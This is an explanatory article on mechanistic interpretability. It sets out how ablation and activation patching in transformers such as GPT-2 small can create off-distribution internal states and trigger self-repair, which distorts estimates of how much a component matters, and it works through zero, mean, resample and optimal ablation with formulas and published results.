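# Off-distribution states and self-repair when components of a neural network are ablated or patched

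## What do ablation and patching do to a network, and what are they meant to show?

Ablation and activation patching are techniques in mechanistic interpretability, which studies what computations a trained neural network performs and which of its parts perform them. In both, a researcher runs the network on an input, overwrites the output of one part partway through, lets the rest of the computation continue, and looks at how the final output changes. A large change suggests that the part matters for the behaviour under study, and a small one suggests that it does not. Neuroscientists reason similarly from brain lesions, and geneticists from animals in which they have disabled a single gene.

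This inference can be wrong for two reasons. Overwriting a value can put the network in an *off-distribution state*, a set of internal activations that doesn't occur on its normal inputs, and some of the observed change may come from how unusual that state is. Later parts of the network may also change their output in a way that offsets the loss. Researchers call this *self-repair*, and it can make an important part look unimportant.

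This subject matters for AI safety because claims about which parts of a model are responsible for a behaviour rest largely on ablation and patching experiments. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* lists several such claims, including that certain attention heads help language models learn from examples in their prompt, which researchers supported by removing those heads. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) hoped that reverse engineering would explain the safety problems of current models and help anticipate those of future ones. A faulty test of which parts matter would make both harder.

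### The transformer as a sum

Most of the experiments use transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and an MLP block, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. GPT-2 small, which many of these studies use, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

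Every head and every MLP block reads from a running total and adds its own output back into it. Elhage and colleagues call this total the *residual stream*. It does no processing of its own: at any point it is simply the embedding plus everything that earlier parts have added. At the last token position, where the model predicts the next token, its final value is

$$r = e + \sum_i c_i$$

where $e$ is the embedding and $c_i$ is the output of component $i$. A *component* can be any part whose output a researcher can replace, such as a whole layer, a single head, an MLP block, a neuron or a direction in activation space.

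Two more steps turn $r$ into a prediction. A normalization step rescales it. In the version that McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, describe, the model divides $r$ by $\sigma(r)$, the square root of the average of its squared entries; GPT-2 uses a close relative, LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean. A final matrix, the unembedding, then gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a *logit*. Writing $w_y$ for the row of that matrix that belongs to token $y$, with the learned constants of the normalization folded in, the logit is

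$$\ell_y = \frac{w_y \cdot r}{\sigma(r)} = \frac{1}{\sigma(r)}\Big(w_y \cdot e + \sum_i w_y \cdot c_i\Big)$$

A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities.

When $\sigma(r)$ is held fixed, the logit is a sum to which each component contributes $w_y \cdot c_i / \sigma(r)$. Only this last step is additive, though. The output of a head in layer 10 depends on the residual stream it reads, and so on what the nine earlier layers wrote there. Changing one term of the sum can therefore change later terms and $\sigma(r)$.

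### The indirect object identification task

Many of the results come from one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named the task and tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other.

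Wang and colleagues found that 26 of the model's attention heads carry out the task in roughly that way. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Others pass this information on and steer attention away from "John". At the last position, three *name mover heads* then attend to "Mary" and copy the name into the residual stream, which raises its logit. A set of components that together carry out a task is called a circuit.

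To measure how well the model does, they used the *logit difference*:

$$\mathrm{LD} = \ell_{\text{Mary}} - \ell_{\text{John}}$$

Under softmax, a logit difference of $d$ makes the correct name $e^d$ times as probable as the wrong one. GPT-2 small's average difference over 100,000 such sentences was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and it gave the correct name the higher probability 99.3% of the time. The correct name's probability averaged only 49%, since the model also assigns probability to every other word in the vocabulary.

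Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give two reasons to prefer the logit difference to a probability. First, a component that raises the logits of both names equally, because it detects that some name should come next, cancels out of the difference, which leaves only effects on the choice between Mary and John. Second, the measure suits a model that adds its components' outputs together. A component can add a fixed amount to a logit, but the effect on the probability depends on the model's other contributions to the logits. Adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. However, the logit difference can rise just because the wrong answer's logit has fallen, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the separate logits too.

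### Overwriting a component

*Ablation* replaces a component's output with a value that carries no information about the current input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, say that ablation should measure how well the model could have done on the task without the component. The experimenter should therefore change only the component's value in the model, and the new value should be statistically independent of the input.

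Causal inference has a notation for such interventions. Let $C$ be the component, $c(x)$ the output it naturally produces on input $x$, and $Y(x)$ the quantity of interest, for instance the logit of the correct token. Then

$$Y(x \mid \mathrm{do}(C = \tilde{c}))$$

is the value of $Y$ when the experimenter sets $C$ to $\tilde{c}$ from outside, whatever its normal inputs would have made it, and lets the rest of the network run. The three standard kinds of ablation differ only in the choice of $\tilde{c}$, where $D$ stands for a dataset of inputs:

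- Zero ablation: $\tilde{c} = 0$
- Mean ablation: $\tilde{c} = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\,[c(x')]$
- Resample ablation: $\tilde{c} = c(x')$, with $x'$ drawn at random from $D$

Zero ablation is the easiest to carry out, but there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value. Wang and colleagues point out that later components may rely on an earlier component's average output as a constant, and they found that zero ablation gave noisy results. They used mean ablation instead, which removes only the information that varies across the dataset. For example, if a head's output always indicates that a name goes here, and also which name, mean ablation removes only the information about which name.

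The choice of dataset therefore determines what the ablation removes. Every IOI sentence repeats one name, so averaging activations over IOI sentences would preserve the information that a name is repeated, which the circuit uses. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names.

Resample ablation replaces a component's output with one it produced on another input. A single draw can be unrepresentative, so experimenters average the effects over several draws; McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts. Mean ablation instead averages the component's *outputs* and then runs the model once per input, whereas resample ablation runs the model once per draw and averages the *effects*. In a nonlinear network, the two methods can give different results. Li and Janson propose *optimal ablation*, which replaces the output with the constant that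 reduces performance least.

*Activation patching* also overwrites a component with its value from another input, but here the experimenter picks that input on purpose. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs. In their IOI experiments it goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, in which John gives the drink, and store the output of every head.
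2. Run it on a corrupted prompt that differs in one word, so that Mary gives the drink and the right answer becomes "John".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one head's output with the value stored in step 1.

They then compute how far the patch has moved the model back towards its clean answer:

$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

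A value of 1 means that patching the one head completely restored the clean behaviour, and 0 means that it had no effect. The two prompts differ only in who does the giving, so the result concerns only that difference. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from a prompt about the Louvre identifies components that deal with the landmark, while patching from the same sentence in Italian identifies those that deal with the language.

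An experimenter can also copy values the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one. This shows which components are *necessary* to maintain a behaviour, whereas copying clean values into a corrupted run shows which are *sufficient* to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why the two results can differ, using a toy circuit in which either of two components, A or B, is enough to produce the output. Restoring either one alone brings the behaviour back, but corrupting either one alone does no harm because the other still works. Someone who only corrupts components one at a time would conclude that neither plays any part.

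Papers differ in how they use "ablation" and "patching". Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, treat patching as one type of ablation, though they note that "ablation" usually suggests deleting something and "patching" suggests editing it. The two perform the same operation on the network but differ in whether the source is a random input or a deliberately matched one.

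### Direct and total effect

A component can affect the prediction directly, by adding its own term to the final sum, and indirectly, by supplying information that later components use. This distinction comes from causal inference. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) explains it with a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug's total effect includes the aspirin's effect. Its direct effect is the effect it would have if every patient kept taking as much aspirin as they did before treatment.

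Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied this framework to language models, with neurons and attention heads in the role of the aspirin. They noted that a researcher can run the same sentence through the same model under any number of interventions, whereas in medicine nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated.

McGrath and colleagues give the definitions in do-notation. The *total effect* of replacing $c(x)$ with $\tilde{c}$ is

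$$\mathrm{TE} = Y(x \mid \mathrm{do}(C = \tilde{c})) - Y(x)$$

Everything after the component may respond to the change, so this is what an ordinary ablation measures. For the *direct effect*, let $R$ stand for all the other components and $r_0(x)$ for the values they had in the undamaged run:

$$\mathrm{DE} = Y(x \mid \mathrm{do}(C = \tilde{c},\; R = r_0(x))) - Y(x)$$

Now nothing else may respond. If the normalization factor stays at its original value too, every other term in the logit cancels, and the direct effect reduces to

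$$\mathrm{DE} = \frac{w_y \cdot (\tilde{c} - c(x))}{\sigma(r)}$$

Calculating a component's direct effect on a token's logit requires only the component's old and new outputs and the token's row of the unembedding matrix, not a second run of the whole model. A component has no direct effect on the prediction at token positions before the last one, because its information can reach the final position only through a later attention head.

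McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect of an ablation to be at least as large as the direct effect, because removing a component takes away its direct contribution to the output and might also break later components that depend on it. But in most layers of the model they studied, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect.

### One head, two numbers

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give an example with simple figures. An attention head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. The experimenter resample-ablates it with its output on unrelated text, which adds roughly nothing to that logit, so the direct effect of the ablation is about −0.5. But the logit falls by only 0.2. Since the logit is a sum, the remainder has to come from somewhere else in it:

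$$\underbrace{-0.2}_{\text{total effect}} = \underbrace{-0.5}_{\text{direct effect}} + \underbrace{0.3}_{\text{change in everything else}}$$

The ablation result of −0.2 alone has two possible explanations. The head could add 0.2 to the logit with no compensation from the rest of the network, or it could add 0.5 and the rest of the network could compensate for 0.3 of that when it is removed. The direct effect shows that the second explanation is correct for this head. Studies of self-repair compare the direct effect with the ablation result to distinguish these cases.

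How much the head matters has two defensible answers. The model would do 0.2 worse without it, but 0.5 is a better estimate of what the head contributes when the model is working normally. The two can differ widely in practice. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ablated all three name mover heads in GPT-2 small, the logit difference on their IOI prompts changed by only 0.28 from an original 2.57, because *backup heads*, which contribute more when the usual heads are gone, made up for much of the loss.

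Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which overwriting a component can do damage. *Deletion* is the loss of the information that the component carried, which is what the experimenter wants to measure. *Spoofing* is the insertion of false information. Suppose the replacement for a name mover head's output comes from a sentence about Alice. The residual stream may now contain a signal for "Alice" in a sentence that never mentions her, and later components then receive a combination of signals that may never have occurred in training. Any resulting harm is included in the total effect, although the loss of the head's original output did not cause it.

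Spoofing tends to make a component look more important than it is, and self-repair tends to make it look less important, so the two can offset each other. If false information had lowered the logit in Rushing and Nanda's example by a further 0.3, the total effect would have been −0.5, equal to the direct effect, and the experimenter would have had no reason to suspect either problem.

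## Does ablation create internal states that no real input produces?

Usually it does, though each method does so in its own way. The term "off-distribution" covers three different conditions:

- *Unnatural value*: the component never produces the replacement value on a normal input.
- *Unnatural combination*: the component does produce that value on some inputs, but never alongside the values that the other components have in this run.
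- *Unnatural downstream state*: layers after the ablated component enter states that they never reach on normal inputs.

An unnatural value or combination may or may not lead to an unnatural downstream state, depending on what the later layers compute from it.

Whether an activation is normal depends on the set of inputs it is compared with. A head's output on a page of computer code is normal for the model as a whole, but perhaps not for a sentence about Mary and John. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists this comparison set, or reference distribution, among the choices that experimenters often leave implicit. Activations are also long lists of real numbers that almost never repeat exactly, so in practice researchers ask whether a vector lies in the region that natural vectors occupy, or how far outside it lies.

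### A network with two natural states

Suppose two components, $a$ and $b$, each output a single number. Both indicate whether a noun is singular or plural, so they always agree. Half of all inputs produce the state $(a, b) = (1, 1)$ and the other half produce $(-1, -1)$. An experimenter now ablates $a$.

The average of $a$ is 0, so zero ablation and mean ablation are the same here. Both turn $(1, 1)$ into $(0, 1)$, which no real input produces because $a$ is never 0 on real inputs. Resample ablation copies $a$ from a random input. Half the time the copied value matches the old one and nothing changes. Otherwise $(1, 1)$ becomes $(-1, 1)$, a pair that no real input produces, although each value is common on its own.

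Whether this matters depends on the units that take $a$ and $b$ as input. Suppose one later unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - 0.5)$ and another computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. On natural states $a$ and $b$ are equal, so the first unit always outputs 0, while the second outputs either 2 or 0. The table shows what happens for an input whose natural state is $(1, 1)$.

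| What replaces $a$ | State | $\mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - 0.5)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $(1, 1)$ | 0 | 2 |
| Zero or the mean | $(0, 1)$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| A resampled value of 1 | $(1, 1)$ | 0 | 2 |
| A resampled value of −1 | $(-1, 1)$ | 1.5 | 0 |

Resampling inserts only natural values, yet it can activate the normally silent unit three times as strongly as mean ablation does. When $b = -1$, the unit stays silent under every replacement in the table. When $b = 1$, mean ablation always gives 0.5, while resampling gives 1.5 half of the time. The unit's average output over all inputs is therefore higher under resampling (0.375) than under mean ablation (0.25).

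For $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b)$ the order is reversed, so neither method is always milder. Mean ablation gives an output of 1, which never occurs on a real input, whereas resampling gives only 0 or 2.

Activation patching can create the same mismatch as resampling. If the patch comes from an input with the state $(-1, -1)$, the result is again $(-1, 1)$. Using closely matched prompts limits the mismatch between the patched component and the rest of the network to whatever differs between the prompts, but this remaining mismatch is intentional.

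Optimal ablation instead uses the constant that does the least damage. If the normally silent unit were the only source of damage, any constant of 0.5 or more would be optimal, because it would keep the unit at 0 for both values of $b$. The experimenter might then use $a = 0.7$, which never occurs naturally but does no damage in this case.

### Why zero is an arbitrary value

A small change to a network's parameters can move the zero point without altering anything the network does. Suppose that a head adds $c(x)$ to the residual stream and that its layer also adds a fixed bias $\beta$, as in GPT-2. Now add a constant vector $k$ to the head's output and subtract it from the bias:

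$$c(x) + \beta = \big(c(x) + k\big) + \big(\beta - k\big)$$

The two versions of the network give the same output on every input, but zero-ablating the head leaves $\beta$ in the first and $\beta - k$ in the second, so the experiment can give different results for them. Mean ablation leaves $\mathbb{E}[c(x)] + \beta$ in both.

Real models contain extreme cases of this. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few numbers in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. They count an activation as *massive* if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. When the input to LLaMA2-7B is a short sentence, at most four of the roughly 40,000 numbers in the residual stream after a given layer are massive. These activations occur in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop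 or line break.

These numbers hardly depend on the text. Over 100 sequences, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, so zero is about 18 standard deviations from its mean. In LLaMA2-13B, the largest averaged −1,278 with a standard deviation of 15, so zero is more than 80 standard deviations away.

Sun and colleagues overwrote the massive activations once, at the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the model run. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Setting the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B to zero raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.47 to infinity. Its average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%, about what guessing would give. Setting the same activations to their averages instead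 left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94%. Zeroing an equal number of activations of ordinary size did no harm.

These four numbers carry almost no information about the text. Sun and colleagues conclude that they work as fixed biases, which the model depends on but which barely vary from one input to the next. Someone who had seen only the zero ablation would wrongly conclude that they carry essential information about the text.

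The damage from zeroing differs greatly between models, though. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on more than a dozen models, with the special token that normally marks the beginning of a text included. These are some of their perplexities on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
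| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | $2.76 \times 10^{24}$ | 6.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | $2.62 \times 10^{7}$ | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Zero was a highly unnatural value for all of these activations, yet setting them to zero barely harmed Phi-4 and Falcon-2-11B. Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models would break. A replacement's distance from the natural values is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it does.

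The mean works so well here because a massive activation is nearly constant, so its average is close to a value it actually takes. This also depends on averaging over the right cases. Owen and colleagues computed separate means for the first token and for later ones, whose activations differ greatly in scale. In their IOI experiments, Wang and colleagues averaged within each sentence pattern to preserve grammatical information, since the same position can hold a verb in one pattern and a name in another.

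When a component's output varies a lot, replacing it with its mean can be as unnatural as replacing it with zero. For example, a name mover head's average output over sentences with many different names is a blend that the head would not produce for any one of those sentences.

### The case for resampling

Resample ablation only inserts values that the component produces on real inputs. In 2022, Redwood Research used it as the basis of causal scrubbing, a method that tests an explanation of a network by resampling every activation that should not matter if the explanation is right.

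Their argument starts from what researchers mean when they call a component unimportant for some behaviour. A sensible reading is that the component's output carries no information the behaviour needs. Researchers can't mean that nothing uses the output at all, because replacing it with enormous numbers would wreck almost any real network. Later components may still rely on its usual size, average and spread. Replacing the output with its value on a random input preserves these properties and only breaks the output's connection to the current input.

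Two of Redwood Research's three objections to zero and mean ablation are that both can insert values the component never produces, and that the effect on performance is then unpredictable, because training never had to make the network behave sensibly at those values. They give the example of a model that predicts a number and happens to predict higher when a certain component is set to its mean. Mean ablation makes the component look useful on data where the model already guesses too high, and improves the model on data where it guesses too low, even though the component does nothing relevant in either case.

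The remaining objection is that replacing an activation with a constant removes variation that the model may depend on. For example, a network trained with dropout, which sets random parts of the network to zero, might learn to use module M3 whenever module M2 is zero. Zero-ablating M2 would then activate M3, so performance would barely change and M2 would look irrelevant. Resampling M2 wouldn't activate this backup, so performance would drop, showing that the model normally uses M2. Zero-ablation is misleading here even though M2 was often zero during training.

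The argument holds only partly in the two-component network. Resampling preserves the distribution of $a$ taken alone, but it still has the unpredictable effects on performance that Redwood Research say random replacements avoid. If the model adds the output of $\mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - 0.5)$ to a numerical prediction, mean ablation raises the prediction by 0.25 on average and resampling raises it by 0.375. Either shift will appear to harm or improve performance depending on whether the original prediction was too high or too low. Training did not shape the network's behaviour at $(-1, 1)$ any more than at $(0, 1)$.

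Redwood Research partly acknowledge the problem in discussing how to resample several components at once. They want the inputs to each part of the network to remain "somewhat reasonable", with some of their usual correlations, but say they are not sure which correlations matter. Their algorithm therefore uses the same random input for all the supposedly unimportant activations that feed into a given part. Applied to both $a$ and $b$, this would produce only $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, which are natural. But it would test a different claim, that the two components together don't matter. To test $a$ alone, an experimenter has to leave $b$ unchanged and accept the mismatch.

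### Why swapping parts of natural states creates unnatural ones

The two-component network is an example of a more general result. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that some swaps of single coordinates between natural states produce an unnatural state, unless the natural region has a particular shape.

They illustrate this with a region in the form of a disc with centre $c$ and radius $r$. Take two natural states on its edge, one directly to the right of the centre and one directly above it:

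$$h^{\text{src}} = c + (r, 0), \qquad h^{\text{trg}} = c + (0, r)$$

Patching the first coordinate of $h^{\text{src}}$ into $h^{\text{trg}}$ gives

$$\hat{h} = c + (r, r), \qquad \lVert \hat{h} - c \rVert = \sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2}$$

The patched state is about 41% further from the centre than any natural state can be, even though each of its coordinates, taken alone, occurs in natural states.

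The general proof works in any number of dimensions. Suppose that swapping coordinates never leads out of the natural region. Choose any list of values $t_1, \dots, t_d$, each of which occurs in its own coordinate in at least one natural state. Start with a natural state whose first coordinate is $t_1$. Copy in the second coordinate from a natural state where it equals $t_2$. By assumption the result is still natural. Continue with the third coordinate and so on, and the state eventually becomes $(t_1, \dots, t_d)$, which must therefore be natural as well. Since the choice of values was free, the region has to contain every combination of values that its coordinates take separately:

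$$\mathcal{M} = I_1 \times I_2 \times \cdots \times I_d$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the natural region and $I_i$ is the set of values that coordinate $i$ takes in it. The converse is immediate, because a swap then only turns one permitted combination into another.

If the region is also convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points, every $I_i$ is an interval and the region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Non-convex regions can also be safe under swapping, such as the set of four points $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$. The set containing only $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ is not safe.

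The same reasoning applies when each "coordinate" is the whole output of a component. Swaps are then safe only if the values one component can take never depend on the other components' outputs. This is unlikely in a transformer, since the heads in a layer all read the same residual stream and will often respond to the same features of the text. Everything downstream of a patch is recomputed from the new value, so the mismatch is with components in the same layer and earlier ones. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) works out which joint states such single patches can reach. An experimenter can avoid any mismatch by replacing the entire residual stream at every token position, but the rest of the run is then identical to the run on the other input and reveals nothing about a single component.

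The theorem guarantees only that some swaps leave the natural region, and these may be few and may go only slightly outside it. If both states are drawn uniformly at random from the disc, just under one swap in ten ends up outside. How often and how far interventions on real models leave the natural region has to be measured.

### How far interventions move real activations

Grant and colleagues measured this for three popular techniques. All three overwrite activations and then let the model continue running, though none is a standard ablation.

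*Mean-difference patching* adds a fixed vector to an activation. The vector is the average activation in one condition minus the average in another, and adding it should turn a case of the second condition into a case of the first. Grant and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on how a language model tracks which attribute belongs to which entity, using 100 contexts and every layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

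A *sparse autoencoder* is a small separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, which researchers try to interpret. To intervene with it, they replace the model's original activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which is supposed to change nothing. Grant and colleagues took 2,000 reconstructions from layer 25 of the same Llama model.

*Distributed alignment search* is a method for finding the directions in activation space that encode a particular variable. It learns a change of coordinates that isolates the variable in a few coordinates, then swaps their values between two inputs. The training objective is for the swap to change the model's answer as predicted. Here the sample was 1,000 patched vectors from a 7-billion-parameter model.

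The main measure was the Earth Mover's Distance, which is the smallest average distance that one set of points has to travel to turn into another. For $N$ natural vectors $h_i$ and $N$ patched vectors $\hat{h}_j$, it is

$$\mathrm{EMD} = \min_{\pi} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert h_i - \hat{h}_{\pi(i)} \rVert$$

where $\pi$ runs over all ways of pairing the two sets off. Grant and colleagues used a fast approximation to it. Even two samples of natural vectors are some distance apart, so they needed a baseline. For each patched vector they found the natural vector that the intervention was meant to imitate, and they computed the distance between these target vectors and the natural sample.

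In all three cases the patched vectors lay further from the natural ones than the baseline, even for methods that changed the model's behaviour as intended with high accuracy. Grant and colleagues stress that the result shows only that the divergence exists, not that conclusions drawn with these methods are wrong.

They also found that an intervention can succeed with much less divergence from natural vectors. In an artificial task with ten classes, they trained a version of distributed alignment search only to produce the right answers. It succeeded 99.7% of the time, and its patched vectors had a distance of 0.032 from natural ones along the two coordinates that mattered. When they instead trained it to keep patched vectors close to natural ones that encode the same values, the distance fell to 0.007 and the success rate was 99.9%.

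Different measures detect different kinds of unnatural state. The Earth Mover's Distance here compares whole activation vectors, so it can detect unnatural combinations of coordinates. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, checks each component separately and flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance from the component's average exceeds 2. For a single number, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations from the average.

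Such a test would flag nothing in the two-component network, where $a$ has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A resampled value of −1 scores 1, the same as any natural value, because the test doesn't take $b$ into account. The mean scores 0, so it looks more typical than any value that $a$ actually takes. Mean ablation always scores 0 on this test because the Mahalanobis distance of an average from itself is 0.

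### What happens in later layers

Most of the evidence about unnatural downstream states is indirect. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) removed as many components as possible from GPT-2 small while keeping its ability to do a single task, such as completing a three-letter acronym. With mean ablation, they shrank the model by 33%, to two attention heads and all the MLP blocks, and it still got every validation example right, but with zero ablation, accuracy collapsed once they had removed more than about 20%.

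They explain the difference by saying that zeros are more likely to push later components off-distribution. That is plausible, but they compared the models' predictions and sizes, not the later activations. Zero ablation also removes a component's constant contribution to the output, which would do some damage even if every later component behaved normally.

Massive activations, a few huge entries in the vectors of certain tokens, show how an unnatural value can spread. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces what happens to these tokens in Llama and Qwen models. The normalization step before each layer rescales the whole vector, and the huge entries dominate the result, so later attention heads receive almost the same vector from these tokens regardless of the text. The heads also direct much of their attention to these tokens. If an experimenter sets the huge entries to zero,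 normalization no longer shrinks the other entries, and the heads receive a detailed vector from a position that normally supplies a nearly constant one.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, recorded the range of values that each neuron in the MLP blocks after the intervention takes in natural runs ending in the same answer, excluding the most extreme 0.1% at either end. They then repeated the intervention while forcing these neurons to stay within their ranges. If the model's preference for its answer shrank, the intervention had depended on neurons being outside their normal range.

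In GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of the interventions that produced the intended answer depended on later neurons being out of range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where the share was about 30% in a test of subject-verb agreement. For that test, Liu and Chen ran a version of distributed alignment search that excluded the directions along which natural activations vary most and the direction that an ordinary search had found. Such a restricted search is more likely than an ordinary patch to produce unusual states, so the 30% figure does not apply to patching in general.

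The low figures for GPT-2 and Pythia also have limits. Liu and Chen counted only interventions that succeeded, and they tested whether the answer depended on out-of-range neurons, not whether any neurons were out of range. Their check also treats each neuron separately. It often failed to detect a hidden pathway that they had built to spread its signal over 128 neurons while keeping each one within its normal range.

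## How much of a measured effect comes from the replacement value?

Li and Janson compare replacements with one another, because a replacement's distance from the natural values is a poor guide to the harm it does. Suppose two replacements both remove everything that a component's output reveals about the input, but one damages the model's predictions more. Both remove the same information, so the extra damage must come from the replacement value.

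### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson attribute such extra damage to spoofing, the false information that a replacement inserts, rather than to deletion, the loss of the original information. Spoofing may lead the model to treat the input as a different one, or the false information may contradict the output of other components.

A classifier with only two possible inputs, each with its own label, can illustrate the difference between deletion and spoofing. The classifier relies on one component to tell the inputs apart. If the experimenter deletes the component's information, a sensible classifier gives each label a probability of 0.5. If the experimenter instead spoofs the component by copying in its value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1.

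They measure damage with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the intact model's predictions $p$ and the ablated model's predictions $q$:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p_y \log \frac{p_y}{q_y}$$

This is 0 when the predictions agree. In the example, the intact classifier gives the right label a probability of 1, so the measure is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ for deletion and infinite for the copied value, even though the classifier has lost the same information in both cases.

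The copied value is also natural, and it puts the classifier in a state that occurs on the other input. Spoofing can therefore happen without an off-distribution state in any of the three senses described earlier. Conversely, an unnatural value is harmless if later layers respond to it as they would to the original.

### Why the best constant does the least damage

Li and Janson call an ablation *total* if the replacement is statistically independent of the input. Zero, mean and resample ablation all qualify. Adding random noise to a component's output is a *partial* ablation, because the noisy value still depends on the original one.

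Let $M(x)$ be the model's predictions on input $x$. The average damage from fixing component $C$ at a constant $a$ is

$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\big[\, D\big(M(X) \,\|\, M(X \mid \mathrm{do}(C = a))\big) \big]$$

Optimal ablation uses the constant $a^*$ that minimizes $g(a)$. Li and Janson prove that no total ablation does less damage, whatever distribution it draws its replacement value from.

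Call the random replacement $A$. Since $A$ is independent of the input, the runs in which it happens to equal $a$ contain the same mix of inputs as all the others, and their average damage is $g(a)$. Averaging over the possible values of $A$ gives the total damage $\Delta$:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_A[g(A)] \;\geq\; g(a^*) = \Delta_{\text{opt}}$$

The inequality holds because an average cannot be lower than the smallest value in it. The proof requires the replacement to be independent of the input, because otherwise an experimenter could replace every output with itself and do no damage.

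The methods can differ when, for example, a component's output $a$ is 1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half. The table gives the average squared error that each replacement causes in two simple models, one that outputs $a$ and one that outputs $a^2$.

| Model's output | Zero or mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| $a^2$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the first model, the component carries all the information. Setting it to 0 gives an error of 1 every time, while resampling gives an error of 4 half the time. The second model outputs 1 on every input, so no information can be lost. Setting the component to 0 still changes the output to 0, and all of the resulting error is spoofing. The optimal constant is 0 in the first model and either 1 or −1 in the second.

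The first row follows a general rule. Li and Janson note that the mean does the least damage of any constant replacement when damage is measured as squared error and the output depends linearly on the component, in a way that doesn't itself vary with the component's value. Under the same conditions, resampling does exactly twice as much damage as the mean. Real networks are highly nonlinear, so the mean can be an arbitrarily poor choice for them.

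### How gradient descent finds the constant

No formula gives $a^*$ for a real network, so Li and Janson search for it:

1. Start with the component's average output on the task.
2. Run the model on a small batch of prompts with the component fixed at the current constant, and calculate how far the predictions diverge from the intact model's.
3. Work out in which direction a small change to the constant would reduce this damage most, and move the constant slightly that way.
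4. Repeat with new batches.

The model's weights stay fixed. In tests of single components, each token position gets its own constant, except that positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt share one. For an attention head, Li and Janson optimize the smaller vector that the head computes before its last matrix maps it into the residual stream. This restricts the replacement's output to directions that the head can use.

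The search may stop short of the true optimum, so the damage it reports is an upper limit on $\Delta_{\text{opt}}$.

### Most of the measured damage on IOI was avoidable

Li and Janson ablated each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on the IOI task, one at a time. Besides the standard methods, they tried *counterfactual ablation*, which replaces a component's output with its output on a matched prompt that lacks the information under study. The matched prompt was the same sentence with other names chosen at random. A variant uses the average output over such prompts.

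| Replacement | Average damage | Optimal damage as a share of this method's (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
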